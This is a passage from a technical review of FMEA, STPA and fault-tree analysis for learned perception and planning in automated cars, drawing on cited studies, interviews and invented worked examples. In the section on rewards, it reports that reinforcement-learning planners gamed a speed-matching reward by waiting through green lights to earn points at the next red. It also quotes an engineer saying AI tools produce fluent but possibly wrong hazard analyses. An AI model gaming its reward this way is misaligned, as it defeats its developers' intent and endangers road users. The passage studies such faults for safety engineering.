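The row about night scenes lists a gap in the data as the cause of missed pedestrians. That is plausible, but the camera may simply record too little light for any network to detect the person. In that case, the team could collect 50,000 night images without much benefit. To test whether the data gap is the cause, the developers have to change the training data and measure the effect.

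The most direct test is to fill the gap and retrain. Suppose a team trains three versions of the camera network and tests each on the same 2,000 labelled pedestrians at night and a separate daytime set (all results are invented):

| Training data | Missed at night | Missed by day |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 20% | 1.0% |
| Original images and 20,000 more by day | 19% | 0.9% |
| Original images and 20,000 more at night | 12% | 1.1% |

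The second network is the control. Without it, the team would credit the night images with all 8 percentage points of the improvement, but one of those points comes from having more images of any kind, so the night images account for 7. The margin for sampling error that Salay and colleagues use is about 2 points for each of these night rates, so chance in the choice of test pedestrians is unlikely to explain the difference.

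Two networks trained on identical images also usually differ a little by chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. The team should train each version several times and compare the spread of results. If the night miss rate varies by 3 percentage points between runs with the same data, a 1-point difference between versions is little evidence that one is better.

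In this experiment, the recommended action of adding night images lowers the miss rate to 12%, which is still far above the daytime rate. The team could add more images and see whether the rate keeps falling. If it levels off, the remaining misses probably need a different remedy, such as a more sensitive camera, a lidar or a lower speed at night.

A team that already has many night images can run the test in reverse by removing them. It replaces a quarter of them with daytime images, then half, then all, and retrains each time. The total number of images stays constant. If misses at night rise steadily as more night images are removed, the data are a cause. This saves the cost of new recordings, but it requires several full training runs and doesn't work for conditions missing from the original dataset.

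Tracing an error back to individual training images avoids most of the retraining. One technique, the influence function, estimates how the network's error on a missed pedestrian x would change if a training image z counted slightly more:

influence(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the training loss, ∇L shows how the loss on one image changes with each of the network's weights, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. A positive result means that giving z more weight in training would increase the error on x. If the images with the highest values show people in the dark whom the annotators missed, the team has good reason to suspect the labels.

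The estimate is rough for large networks. With ten million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, so engineers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss. The team should therefore correct the suspicious labels and retrain to confirm the result. Tracing can rank only images in the training set, which matters for the night row because the method cannot identify images that nobody collected.

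The Qualcomm paper describes an experiment with driving data that tested the effect of overlap between training and test sets, which should be independent. Some networks map the lanes and kerbs around a car from its sensor data. Developers often train and test them on the public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2, where many of the same places appear in both the training and test recordings. A network can then score well partly by memorising streets. When researchers divided the data so that no location appeared in both sets, performance dropped significantly. They also found that some earlier conclusions about which network designs work best might be misleading.

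This experiment strongly supports the ML FMEA row under step 10 in which Schmitt and colleagues warn that a test set derived from the training data can give a false sense of reliability. The map networks looked better than they were because they were tested this way. The experiment is weaker evidence for the rows about missing data, because the researchers changed where the images came from, not whether they covered conditions such as darkness. To claim that a gap in its night data causes missed pedestrians, a team still has to run the comparison on its own network.

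## Analysing a planner, which has no correct answer to compare with

Engineers can test whether a gap in the training data causes missed pedestrians by counting the misses before and after retraining. They have no such count for a planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. If a lorry ahead slows down, the car can brake early and gently, brake later and harder, or change lane, and all three may be safe.

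Czarnecki and Kuwajima define a perception error by comparison with what was really there, and note that neither prediction nor planning has such a ground truth. A prediction is wrong if it leaves out a likely future, such as another car turning where it plausibly might. Engineers can only judge a plan's quality or measure how far it departs from a desired driving policy. Distance from a human driver's trajectory is a poor substitute, because a trajectory midway between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right is close to two good trajectories but hits the obstacle.

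The harm from a bad plan may also come late. A car that moves into a short gap between two lorries may have to brake hard five seconds later, even if every step after the move was reasonable. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in training. Much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at its end, so it is hard to tell which earlier decision caused a bad result.

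### Failure modes as broken constraints

An analyst can still list failure modes by writing down what every acceptable trajectory has in common. The limits in this table come from Conrad and Schildbach's (2024) study of a motorway planner, *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*.

| Failure mode | Constraint that the plan breaks | Can the constraint give way in an emergency? |
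|---|---|---|
| Too close | The path avoids every object, with 20 cm to spare for steering errors at 130 km/h | No |
| Too late | A new trajectory arrives within 30 milliseconds | Briefly, while the previous plan is still usable |
| Undrivable | The tyres do not slip, even at the lowest expected friction | Partly |
| Uncomfortable | The car does not accelerate, brake or jerk excessively | Yes |
| Illegal | The car keeps to its lane and the speed limit | Yes |
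| No plan at all | The planner finds a trajectory that satisfies the constraints | No, another system has to take over |

A perception table does not need the last column, because missing a pedestrian is always an error. But for a planner, crossing a lane marking is a failure on an empty road and the right decision when a lost wheel lies in the lane. The team therefore has to rank the constraints before it can call a trajectory a failure. The constraints also do not cover excessive caution. A car that waits indefinitely where two lanes merge breaks none of them, so Conrad and Schildbach had to list this deadlock separately.

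### A motorway planner under ISO 21448

Conrad and Schildbach's planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds it predicts the car's motion over the next six seconds, in 120 steps, and a numerical solver searches for the steering and engine commands with the lowest cost. In simplified form:

cost = −progress + Σ (distance from lane centre + closeness to obstacles + harshness of the commands)

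Each cost term has a weight, and the solver may consider only trajectories that satisfy the constraints. Engineers wrote the model of the car, the cost terms and the constraints, and set the weights by hand, so this planner is not learned.

The study treats the planner as an element out of context, which means that a supplier develops it without knowing the car it will go into. ISO 21448 allows this if the supplier writes down its assumptions and the carmaker later checks them. The planner must serve three functions on German motorways, from lane centring to a highway pilot that drives by itself. Conrad and Schildbach assume that it receives a fully accurate map, a complete list of nearby objects and a reliable prediction of their movements. This makes the analysis much easier, because any bad plan must then be the planner's error, but the carmaker has to deal with imperfect inputs later.

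Conrad and Schildbach applied seven of the analysis methods that ISO 21448 recommends and found 14 insufficiencies and 40 triggering conditions. The table lists each finding only under the first method that produced it.

| Method | New insufficiencies | New triggering conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions and scenarios | 7 | 8 | A stationary queue lies just beyond the six seconds that the planner covers |
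| System architecture | 2 | 5 | In a side wind, the planner and the steering controller both correct the path, and the car oscillates |
| Links to other modules | 1 | 2 | A wild boar appears, and the solver runs out of time |
| The algorithm and its outputs | 4 | 4 | An uneven load makes the planner's model of the car inaccurate |
| Extreme values | 0 | 3 | The lowest friction coincides with the least stiff tyres |
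| Conditions known from other systems | 0 | 4 | Direct sunlight makes lane markings unrecognisable |
| Road layouts and road signs | 0 | 14 | The hard shoulder becomes a traffic lane |

The last three methods added 21 situations but no new weakness. This may be partly because they were applied last, after the earlier methods had found the obvious weaknesses. But the result also suggests that a team finds a planner's weaknesses mainly by studying its specification and algorithm, which is possible only if people wrote them.

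The findings vary in usefulness. One insufficiency is that the planner may generate "unusual, illegal, counter-intuitive, or dangerous" trajectories, which describes a symptom and would fit any planner. The short prediction time is much more specific. A car can stop within the predicted period only if

maximum speed = prediction time × deceleration

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car would have to brake at 36.1/6 = 6.0 m/s², which needs a friction coefficient of about 0.6. The original specification allowed 130 km/h with a coefficient as low as 0.15. At that value the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², and the formula gives a limit of 32 km/h. An engineer can find this contradiction with simple arithmetic, trace it to one design parameter and correct it.

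### What changed, and the missing tests

Conrad and Schildbach's main change is to add a backup planner on a separate computer. The backup ignores comfort and traffic rules and uses a more accurate tyre model, so it can plan manoeuvres close to the car's physical limits. A new module reads each solver's status: an optimal trajectory, a merely acceptable one, proof that none exists, or no answer. If the main planner fails, the module can switch to the backup, reuse a stored plan or request emergency operation.

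To stop the oscillations, the planner keeps the first 200 milliseconds of each plan fixed. This also lets the solver take up to 180 milliseconds in difficult moments, but at 130 km/h the car travels 7.2 metres before it can react to something new. The paper considers this delay acceptable because human drivers typically take 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react.

Other changes restrict the conditions in which the car may drive or shift work to the carmaker. The minimum temperature rises from −20 °C to +4 °C, and the motorway must have a game fence. The planner also gets special modes, such as those for wrong-way drivers and for opening a corridor for ambulances in a traffic jam. The rest of the car has to recognise these situations and request the right mode, so some of the planner's insufficiencies become requirements on perception.

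Conrad and Schildbach report no tests of the original planner or the redesign. They describe how to simulate pairs of extreme values, but say that only a large simulation study, which they leave to future work, can confirm whether the suspected problems exist. The redesign might also add problems, such as repeated switching between the two planners. Their work therefore shows that the ISO 21448 methods can produce a long and partly specific list of suspected problems for a planner, but not that the resulting car is safer.

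### From a cost function to a trained planner

A learned planner replaces the solver with a neural network. In imitation learning, which *DriveMLP* (2026) identifies as the dominant approach, the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, it drives in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward, a score the developers define.

The same output constraints apply to a planner. Software can check a trajectory for collisions, speed and grip without knowing how the planner produced it. There is also some evidence for monitoring the output rather than the network's internals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested ways to predict the failures of VAD, a network that covers the whole task from sensing to planning. A monitor that used only the car's own motion and the planned trajectory did better than one that used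 the network's internal representation. Adding the internal representation to the better monitor brought no statistically clear gain.

A network does not return a status as a solver does. It normally produces a trajectory for every input, even when no safe trajectory exists, so the failure "no plan at all" becomes a plan that breaks a constraint. Only a separate check can detect this, and the car still needs a fallback when the check rejects the plan.

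Tracing a bad plan to a cost term does not work for a learned planner either. If a hand-written planner brakes too sharply in front of a following car, an engineer can print the value of each cost term, change one weight and run the same scene again within seconds. A reward function is mathematically a cost function with the sign reversed, as Knox and colleagues explain. But developers use it during training, over millions of scenes, and afterwards only the network's weights remain. To see whether the reward caused the bad plan, they have to change it and retrain the network.

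| Part of the analysis | Model predictive control | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output constraints | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Warning that no safe plan exists | Solver status | Separate check | Separate check |
| Where to look for the cause of a bad plan | Cost terms, constraints, model of the car | Demonstrations, training loss | Reward, training scenarios |
| Test of a suspected cause | Change it and rerun the scene | Change the data or loss and retrain | Change the reward or scenarios and retrain |

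### Rewards and demonstrations as causes

An analyst can examine a reward function before training. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to published research on driving. One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

An invented example shows how easily this happens. A completed trip earns 100 points, half a trip earns 50, and staying parked earns nothing. With a collision penalty of 20, a crash halfway still earns 30. A penalty of 150 puts the crash at −100, which looks safe, but the score for driving equals the score for parking when

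(1 − q) × 100 + q × (−100) = 0

where q is the probability of a crash. The solution is q = 0.5, so this reward still favours driving if the car crashes on two trips in five. To favour parking as soon as the car crashes more than once in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

By this measure, none of the nine functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The functions came from research projects, one of them a racing game, and the calculation doesn't predict how often the trained cars would crash. One reason to keep penalties small is that a planner that loses millions of points for each crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

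In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) observed a reward fault in trained planners. An earlier reward function gave points for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time, and some planners learned to wait through the short green phase and collect points at the next red. Many eventually stopped, but the final planner still approached green lights more slowly than usual. This would make a good FMEA row because the cause is one term of the reward and the effect is visible on the road.

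Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of terms with

reward = share of route completed in this step × penalty factors − final penalty

Each penalty factor lies between 0 and 1, and a collision ends the drive. The total reward is limited, so a car cannot collect more by waiting. The driving score also depended on the batch size used in training. With small batches, planners trained with the old reward scored 34 and those with the new one scored 21. With batches four times as large, planners with the old reward scored only 2, because they often got stuck not driving, while those with the new one scored 38. An analyst who listed only the reward as the cause would have missed the effect of batch size. All these planners received perfect perception data, like the planner in the 2024 study.

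*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions apart from the eight manual checks, and warned that some of these are impractical for a task as complex as driving.

In imitation learning, a planner learns from demonstrations instead of a reward. Human drivers rarely drift half a metre from the lane centre, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small steering error can then take the car into situations unlike the training data, where the planner makes larger errors. In *DriveMLP*, a planner trained in a simulator was substantially more robust to disturbed commands than planners trained only on recordings, which supports this explanation. *CarPlanner* (2025) adds that networks can learn wrong correlations from expert driving. For example, a network might learn to stay stationary because cars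 that are stationary in one recorded frame usually still are in the next. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

### STPA of learned planners

Three groups have published an STPA of a learned planner or controller. STPA starts from commands, so it does not need a correct output for each scene.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that most analysed only the finished system in operation, while just two also covered development. Qi and colleagues then extended the control diagram of an automatic braking system to include the developers who trained it by reinforcement learning. This made "incomplete reward function design" an unsafe control action, which ordinary STPA of the car would not reveal. They rated their own version as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and more difficult, and they did not count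 the dangerous behaviours that only their version found.

Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, covered prediction and planning in a highway pilot. They list 14 representative unsafe control actions, from designing training scenes to asking the driver to take over. One is training that puts fast cruising ahead of safe merging. Another is poor prediction of other cars' lane changes, with four possible causes:

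- too few complex lane changes in the training data
- a network too simple to recognise the early signs
- delays between modules
- a training loss that gives lane changes too little weight

These entries identify causes in the data and the training objective, which the output constraints cannot do. Most of the matching remedies restate the cause as a fix, such as redesigning the loss to improve lane-change prediction. Kou and colleagues did the analysis on paper and did not train a network to test which of the four causes was real.

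*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) includes tests, although it concerns a drone. The researchers could not divide the network into modules, so they divided its task into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They then flew the simulated drone past a tree 20 times at each wind speed.

| Wind (m/s) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
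| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

They concluded from the flight paths that the drone often avoided the tree with the wrong strength. They added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but have not yet published the retraining results. They consider the original drone safe in winds up to 4.5 m/s. That limit is too generous, because one failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%. Even without wind, some flights that counted as successes came closer to the tree than the required 25 cm. A table of broken constraints would have recorded those flights as failures.

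Division by task could work for a car, with phases such as following, merging and leaving the motorway. A team can also derive the categories from the failures themselves. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches for rare collisions of commercial planners and extracts the main patterns, which it calls "eigenfailures". These patterns caused collisions again in the same scenes and in similar ones. They are failure modes that nobody had to think of in advance, but their causes still have to be found.

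### One network from camera to trajectory

All the analyses of planning with perfect inputs depend on an interface, the list of objects that perception passes to the planner. A fault tree uses it to split the top event:

unsafe plan = (person missed AND plan unsafe) OR (person reported AND plan unsafe)

Suppose a car makes 12 unsafe plans in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians (invented figures). The log shows that the detector missed the pedestrian in nine of these cases. In the other three, the planner received the right information but still produced an unsafe plan. The team should therefore work mainly on perception.

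A single end-to-end network has no object list between camera and trajectory. According to *HySAFE-AI* (2025), this frees developers from managing interfaces and errors that cascade from module to module, but makes failures hard to analyse. The team can still count 12 unsafe plans but cannot divide them into nine and three. The top of the fault tree stays the same, because the constraints apply to the trajectory, but the two branches below it merge into one basic event. AIT's *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* accordingly limits its fault-tree method to systems that sense, plan and act in sequence.

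Some designs train the whole chain together but keep separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Kou and colleagues analysed this kind of design because treating the network as a single controller hides what happens between its parts. The analyst can again examine an object list, but it is weaker evidence than before. If the planning module also receives internal signals from perception, it may ignore a person on the list or react to one who is not.

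Engineers can also remove the pedestrian from a recorded scene and see whether the network's plan changes. If it does, the network must have used information about the pedestrian. If it doesn't, the network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or may have detected them and learned to drive on regardless, so the team cannot tell from this test whether to collect more images or correct the reward.

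## What practitioners and comparative studies report

The people who designed these analyses also ran most of the published trials, on examples they chose themselves. Evidence on whether an ordinary engineering department would find the work worthwhile comes from an industry guideline, two sets of interviews and a few comparisons between methods. Of these sources, only the comparisons include measurements, and they cover neural networks the least.

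### The German carmakers' complaint

In its November 2025 volume on software risks, VDA writes that the current FMEA "suffers from methodological limitations" when engineers use it for software. Engineers still analyse software mostly with methods designed for hardware. The work takes too long, and teams can still miss risks if they overlook an operating condition or an interface. Rules from the IATF, an international group that sets quality requirements for the car industry, leave companies little freedom to change the method.

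The VDA volume covers AI models, but the examples in its FMEA chapter, such as faulty state transitions and incomplete interface definitions, come from conventional programs. VDA discusses machine learning mainly in the chapter on SOTIF, where it mentions insufficient training data and asks for machine learning expertise on the team. A company that followed only the FMEA chapter would get little help with the failure modes of a neural network.

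VDA rates 15 methods for each of four phases (concept, design, implementation and test, maintenance) and advises that a combination is often best. The table summarises its guidance on six of the methods.

| Method | Suitable for software? | When to use it | Effort | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality and prioritisation analysis | Yes | Concept and architecture | Medium | No detailed failure analysis |
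| FMEA | Yes | Early development | High | Covers only known states and functions |
| Fault tree | To a limited extent | Early development | High | Follows single failure paths and sets no priorities |
| HAZOP | Yes | Once a detailed design exists | High | Weak on interactions between components |
| STPA | Yes | Once the control structure is known | Medium to high | No risk score, and much longer documentation |
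| FMEA for monitoring and system response | Yes | For the car in customers' hands | High | Covers only known operating states |

VDA criticizes FMEA but still considers it suitable. VDA's procedure for a safety-related project starts with an FMEA of the whole system. For the higher integrity levels of ISO 26262, the team adds a fault tree and a separate safety analysis of the software.

VDA cites practical experience for these judgements but gives no cases, hours or counts of missed risks. The volume is good evidence that people in the industry are dissatisfied, but it does little to show which alternative would find more risks.

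VDA's example closest to a learned component is traffic-sign recognition. It applies the criticality and prioritisation analysis to this function, in which experts rate eleven aspects of the function before a detailed analysis such as an FMEA. Nine get a high priority, and the other two, cybersecurity and recovery from errors, get a medium one. A company could use the result to rank sign recognition against other functions, but it would give a team already working on sign recognition little guidance on where to begin.

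VDA sensibly recommends having the car check signs against map data and radio messages, and testing it with temporary signs, at roadworks and at night. But the only harm in the table is speeding after a misread sign. The table omits sudden braking after the system reads a limit as too low, which drivers of such systems have complained about, and no row covers the network's training images.

### What engineers say in interviews

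For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve professionals about ISO/PAS 8800. The interviewees had an average of 21 years of experience, and two thirds worked in Sweden and a quarter in Germany. Some knew the document, but their companies were not formally applying it. No law requires it, and a company that adopts an early version may have to redo the work when the requirements change.

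One industry researcher, speaking about software in general, thought a complete FMEA impossible because "you usually have millions of failure modes". Even a program with only twenty on/off states has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. VDA partly addresses this problem by saying that an FMEA should cover functions, not lines of code, and that a team can group equivalent failures. For example, the driver, passenger and side airbags can share a failure mode if their signals take the same kind of path. The seven-row table for the pedestrian detector groups failures in a similar way, although each row still covers many different causes.

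It is more troubling that some teams do their analyses late. A functional safety engineer described a fairly common sequence in which programmers write the function first and the systems group completes the hazard analysis afterwards. Another had seen teams leave requirements and documentation until the end. By then, an FMEA can still help to justify a design, but changing the design is expensive. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld point out that late changes are more expensive for AI than for ordinary code, because the team may have to collect new data, retrain the network and verify it again.

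These are individual comments from a small sample, and most interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800 only in general terms and had no practical experience of it. The researchers also developed two aids for companies, which six further professionals evaluated. The aids cover five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, including the one on data, but not clause 13 on safety analysis. The thesis therefore provides more information about the conditions in which engineers would carry out an FMEA of a network than about what they would find.

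Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked practitioners about FMEA and STPA, though not for use in cars. They interviewed 30 people from six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as unfair treatment by a classifier. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewees described their current practice, then saw the two methods and gave their first reactions. Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could usefully structure risk assessment, but would be hard for companies to fit into the fast pace of machine learning work.

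The interviewees imagined using the methods but did not try them. Their problem also differed from that of car companies, which already have safety engineers and hazard ratings and routinely fill in FMEA tables. The warning about pace probably applies to car companies too, since the Chalmers interviews describe the same conflict in the car industry.

Newcomers can easily get the scoring wrong. Rismani and colleagues, for example, describe the detection score as running from least to most likely to be detected, which is the reverse of the usual scale, and then multiply it into the risk priority number. On their scale, a failure with severity 10 and occurrence 4 would score 400 if engineers were almost certain to catch it and 40 if they were almost certain to miss it.

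### What the audience asked Torc

More than 500 people joined Torc's online event on the ML FMEA in 2025, by the host's estimate, and several of their questions were about the method's usefulness. One person asked how it covers "unknown unknowns", dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. The presenters expected experts who go through the pipeline step by step to think of some of these situations, but they did not claim that the method covers them, and they called it one tool among many.

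Somebody else asked how a team can justify a mitigation and measure the remaining risk. The presenters replied that the risk priority number lets a team compare defects, and that the rest has to come from the vehicle's hazard analysis. When a third person asked for criteria to judge how rigorous the mitigations are, Seifert answered that the FMEA doesn't provide them and that the team has to set them at system level. A team can therefore rank a gap in the night images above a labelling error, but cannot tell from the ranking whether fixing either would make the car safe enough.

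A listener remarked that the presentation had left out SOTIF, and gave hallucination by the model as an example. Pennar replied that analysing the training pipeline first should leave far fewer weaknesses for the SOTIF analysis to find. A company could check this by counting the SOTIF findings for networks developed with and without an ML FMEA, but the presenters offered no such count.

They were more persuasive about safety cases. A company has to argue both that its network did well in tests and that a sound process produced it. Test results support the first claim, and an ML FMEA can support the second. Schmitt added that developers and safety assessors often misunderstand each other, and that a shared table gives them common terms.

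### FMEA and STPA on the same system

Becker and colleagues applied both methods to the same hydraulic braking system, which contained no learned component. The two methods' totals are in different units, so they do not show which method is better.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, avoided the problem of units by counting the different software safety requirements that analysts derived with each method. They randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. The students applied fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA to the software of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They worked on paper, with design documents and step-by-step instructions.

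STPA produced a larger number of distinct requirements than the two older methods but took these inexperienced analysts longer. The students' ratings did not differ significantly between the methods for applicability, understandability or ease of use.

A method that produces more findings can still be less efficient if it takes longer. In an invented example, an STPA yields 12 requirements in 90 minutes and an FMEA yields 10 in 60. The FMEA yields more per hour, and its team has half an hour left to look for more. Counting requirements also gives a trivial one the same weight as one that prevents a crash. The count suits STPA because the last step of an STPA is to write requirements, whereas an FMEA team first produces a list of failures.

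The experiment is still the best evidence of its kind here, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner assigned participants at random and gave every group the same systems. It supports a modest preference for STPA when beginners analyse conventional control software. All three systems follow hand-written rules, so the students never had to decide what a neural network should have recognised in an image.

Other support for STPA comes from its advocates. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) applied it to a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental. They identified 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios, and called the method effective and efficient. These counts come from STPA alone, so they are not evidence that an FMEA would have missed any of these. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA,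 and colleagues compared it with the aviation industry's standard process on an aircraft wheel brake. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson's team found that STPA identified hazards the standard process omitted, especially those involving software, people and operations.

| Comparison | Analysts | System | Result | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues: FMEA and STPA | The authors | Hydraulic brakes | Totals in different units | No |
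| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner: fault tree, FMEA and STPA | 21 students | Train doors, anti-lock brakes, aircraft collision avoidance | STPA found more and took longer | No |
| Leveson and colleagues: aviation process and STPA | STPA's developer and colleagues | Aircraft wheel brake | STPA found omitted hazards | No |
| Qi and colleagues: STPA and their extended STPA | The authors | Automatic braking | The extended version found more and took longer | Yes |

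The only comparison involving a learned component is between two versions of STPA and does not include FMEA. Qi and colleagues judged the two versions on six attributes, three for the results and three for the process. Their own version did better on results, which they found unsurprising because it gives an analyst more actions to examine. A similar effect can distort any comparison based on the number of entries, because a more detailed diagram produces longer lists even if the extra entries add little.

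According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Jung and colleagues compared ordinary fault trees with component fault trees, the modular kind on which Zeller built the deficiency trees. They ran the experiment with seven doctoral researchers, then repeated it with eleven industry experts. The results suggested that component fault trees could help people with little experience of fault trees. This mildly supports Zeller's starting point, but not the deficiencies that Zeller added.

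The number of findings that two methods share would be more informative than either total. Suppose that one team uses FMEA and finds 30 causes of missed pedestrians, and another uses STPA and finds 20, of which 12 are also on the first list (all invented). The first team has found 12 of the second team's 20 causes, or 60%. If the teams worked independently and every cause was equally easy to find, the first team has probably found about 60% of all causes, so

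estimated total = 30 / 0.6 = 50

Together the teams have 38 different causes, and a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations suggests that both teams missed about 12 more. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same obscure causes. Even so, paying for a second team could give a company a first idea of how incomplete its analysis is. Comparing only the totals, 30 for FMEA and 20 for STPA, would make FMEA look better and leave out the eight causes that only STPA found.

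### A hazard rated as not safety-relevant

Sometimes a team sees a hazard but decides that it needs no further analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate this with their motorway example, in which the car wrongly offers hands-off driving on a road beside a motorway.

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by severity (S), exposure (E, how often the situation occurs) and controllability (C, how hard it is for people to avoid the harm). For severe injuries that people would probably survive (S2), the ratings are:

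| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | QM |
| E2: low | QM | QM | A |
| E3: medium | QM | A | B |
| E4: high | A | B | C |

The lowest rating is QM, ordinary quality management. Above it are the lettered integrity levels, with stricter requirements from A upwards. The analysts chose S2, E2 and C2, which rated the hazard QM. Only ISO 21448, which leaves exposure out of this first decision, required them to examine it further.

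The functional safety analysis listed the hazard as an unintended activation and then set it aside. That affects later analyses, because under VDA's procedure a team whose project isn't safety-related chooses its own risk analysis and doesn't have to do a fault tree or software safety analysis. If the team then runs an FMEA limited to broken parts, it finds nothing, because the camera, the chip and the code all work. An FMEA based on functions could still catch the problem with a row such as "reports a motorway when the car is on another road", but only if somebody decides to run an FMEA on the component.

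The analysts may have rated the hazard too low. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves point out that drivers may not know the conditions under which the feature is safe, which is a reason to choose C3 and would give level A. For somebody who commutes beside a motorway every day, E4 might be fairer, and that would give level B. A higher rating would bring more analysis, but under ISO 26262 that analysis covers malfunctions, and a network that misjudges an unusual road may not have malfunctioned.

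Abbaspour and colleagues overstate their case when they write that ISO 26262 has no corresponding hazard whenever severity or controllability is 1. The claim holds only if both are 1; in their own rating table, S1 with E4 and C3 gives level B. They are still right in their main point, that a QM rating does not show that a learned component is harmless. But a single constructed example cannot show how often companies dismiss a hazard in this way.

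### A shared table and its false completeness

The best argument for FMEA in these sources is that everybody in the industry can already read one. This matters because a car's software comes from many companies. VDA says a carmaker taking over a supplier's analysis should check whether causes, effects and actions connect, and then compare the supplier's assumptions with its own car. In VDA's example, the comparison shows that a sensor that works reliably up to 85 °C would be installed where the temperature can reach 100 °C, a risk that neither company would have seen alone.

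The same check would work for a camera network. If the supplier's table shows that the miss rate was measured on dry roads, a carmaker that sells in a wet country knows to test it on wet roads. This requires the supplier to share the table, and VDA warns that confidentiality, different rating criteria and incompatible tools often make sharing difficult. An interviewee at Chalmers complained that engineers still collect the evidence for a safety case by hand from many different places. A well-kept table would save them some of this work.

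It is unclear how much work an FMEA table takes. VDA describes the effort for FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP as high but gives no figures, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner timed students on exercises. A manager choosing between an FMEA of the detector and another month of test driving therefore has no figure for the work the FMEA would take.

A full FMEA table can also give people too much confidence. According to VDA, an FMEA is finished when the team has evaluated all relevant functions and no unmanaged risk is left. A team that does not consider people with umbrellas meets this criterion sooner than one that does. VDA acknowledges that FMEA does not guarantee completeness, but reviewers can easily forget this when they see several hundred finished rows.

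AI tools may add to the problem. Using them, like copying old analyses into new projects, can leave a company with a table that nobody has thought through. A system safety engineer told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld that a tool will produce a complete hazard analysis on request, in which every sentence reads well but the content may still be wrong. A functional safety engineer thought that copying, which people already do, was more dangerous than giving an AI tool the context.

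Any method that relies on experts is limited by what they think of. The two lidar specialists at Bosch who drew a graph of missed detections left out traffic density, which Adee and colleagues found only by searching the data for surprises. Guidewords and pipeline steps prompt people to consider more possibilities, and recorded errors can reveal others that nobody considered. Measuring how much each contributes would require giving one team the prompts, another the data and a third neither, on the same network.

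### Failures on the road

The most important missing measurement is whether an FMEA, a fault tree or an STPA of a learned component predicted the failures that drivers later experienced. VDA, the interviewers, the Torc presenters and the student experiment did not measure this. Molloy and McDermid's guidewords describe the fatal crash in Tempe well, but they applied them after the crash, when the sequence of errors was known.

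A company could test how well its FMEA predicts failures using records it should already have, since VDA advises teams to review their analyses when problems occur in the field and to use the lessons in new projects. For a fair test, the company would have to keep a dated copy of the FMEA from before release and compare the causes it lists with the causes of later failures. Matching failures alone would not be enough, because a row such as "misses a pedestrian" matches every missed pedestrian, whatever the cause.

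In an invented example, the old table lists 50 specific causes, ten of them high priority, and engineers later trace 20 dangerous failures to their causes. Twelve of the failures had causes listed in the table, and nine of those causes were rated high priority. The team therefore foresaw 60% of the failures. Its ranking was also useful, because ten causes picked at random from the 50 would account for only two or three of the twelve.

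Preventing failures would distort even this test. If a row in the table leads the team to collect more night images, and the network then stops missing people at night, the row looks like a false alarm. The company would have to judge the method by the rows nobody acted on. Alternatively, analysts could examine an older network without seeing its record of failures, then compare their table with that record.

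Any such evidence for ISO/PAS 8800 can only be recent, because the document appeared in December 2024. One interviewee in the Chalmers thesis estimated that developing a car takes about two years in China and three to four in Europe. At that pace, a European model begun when the document appeared would reach customers between late 2027 and late 2028, and its failures would take longer to accumulate.
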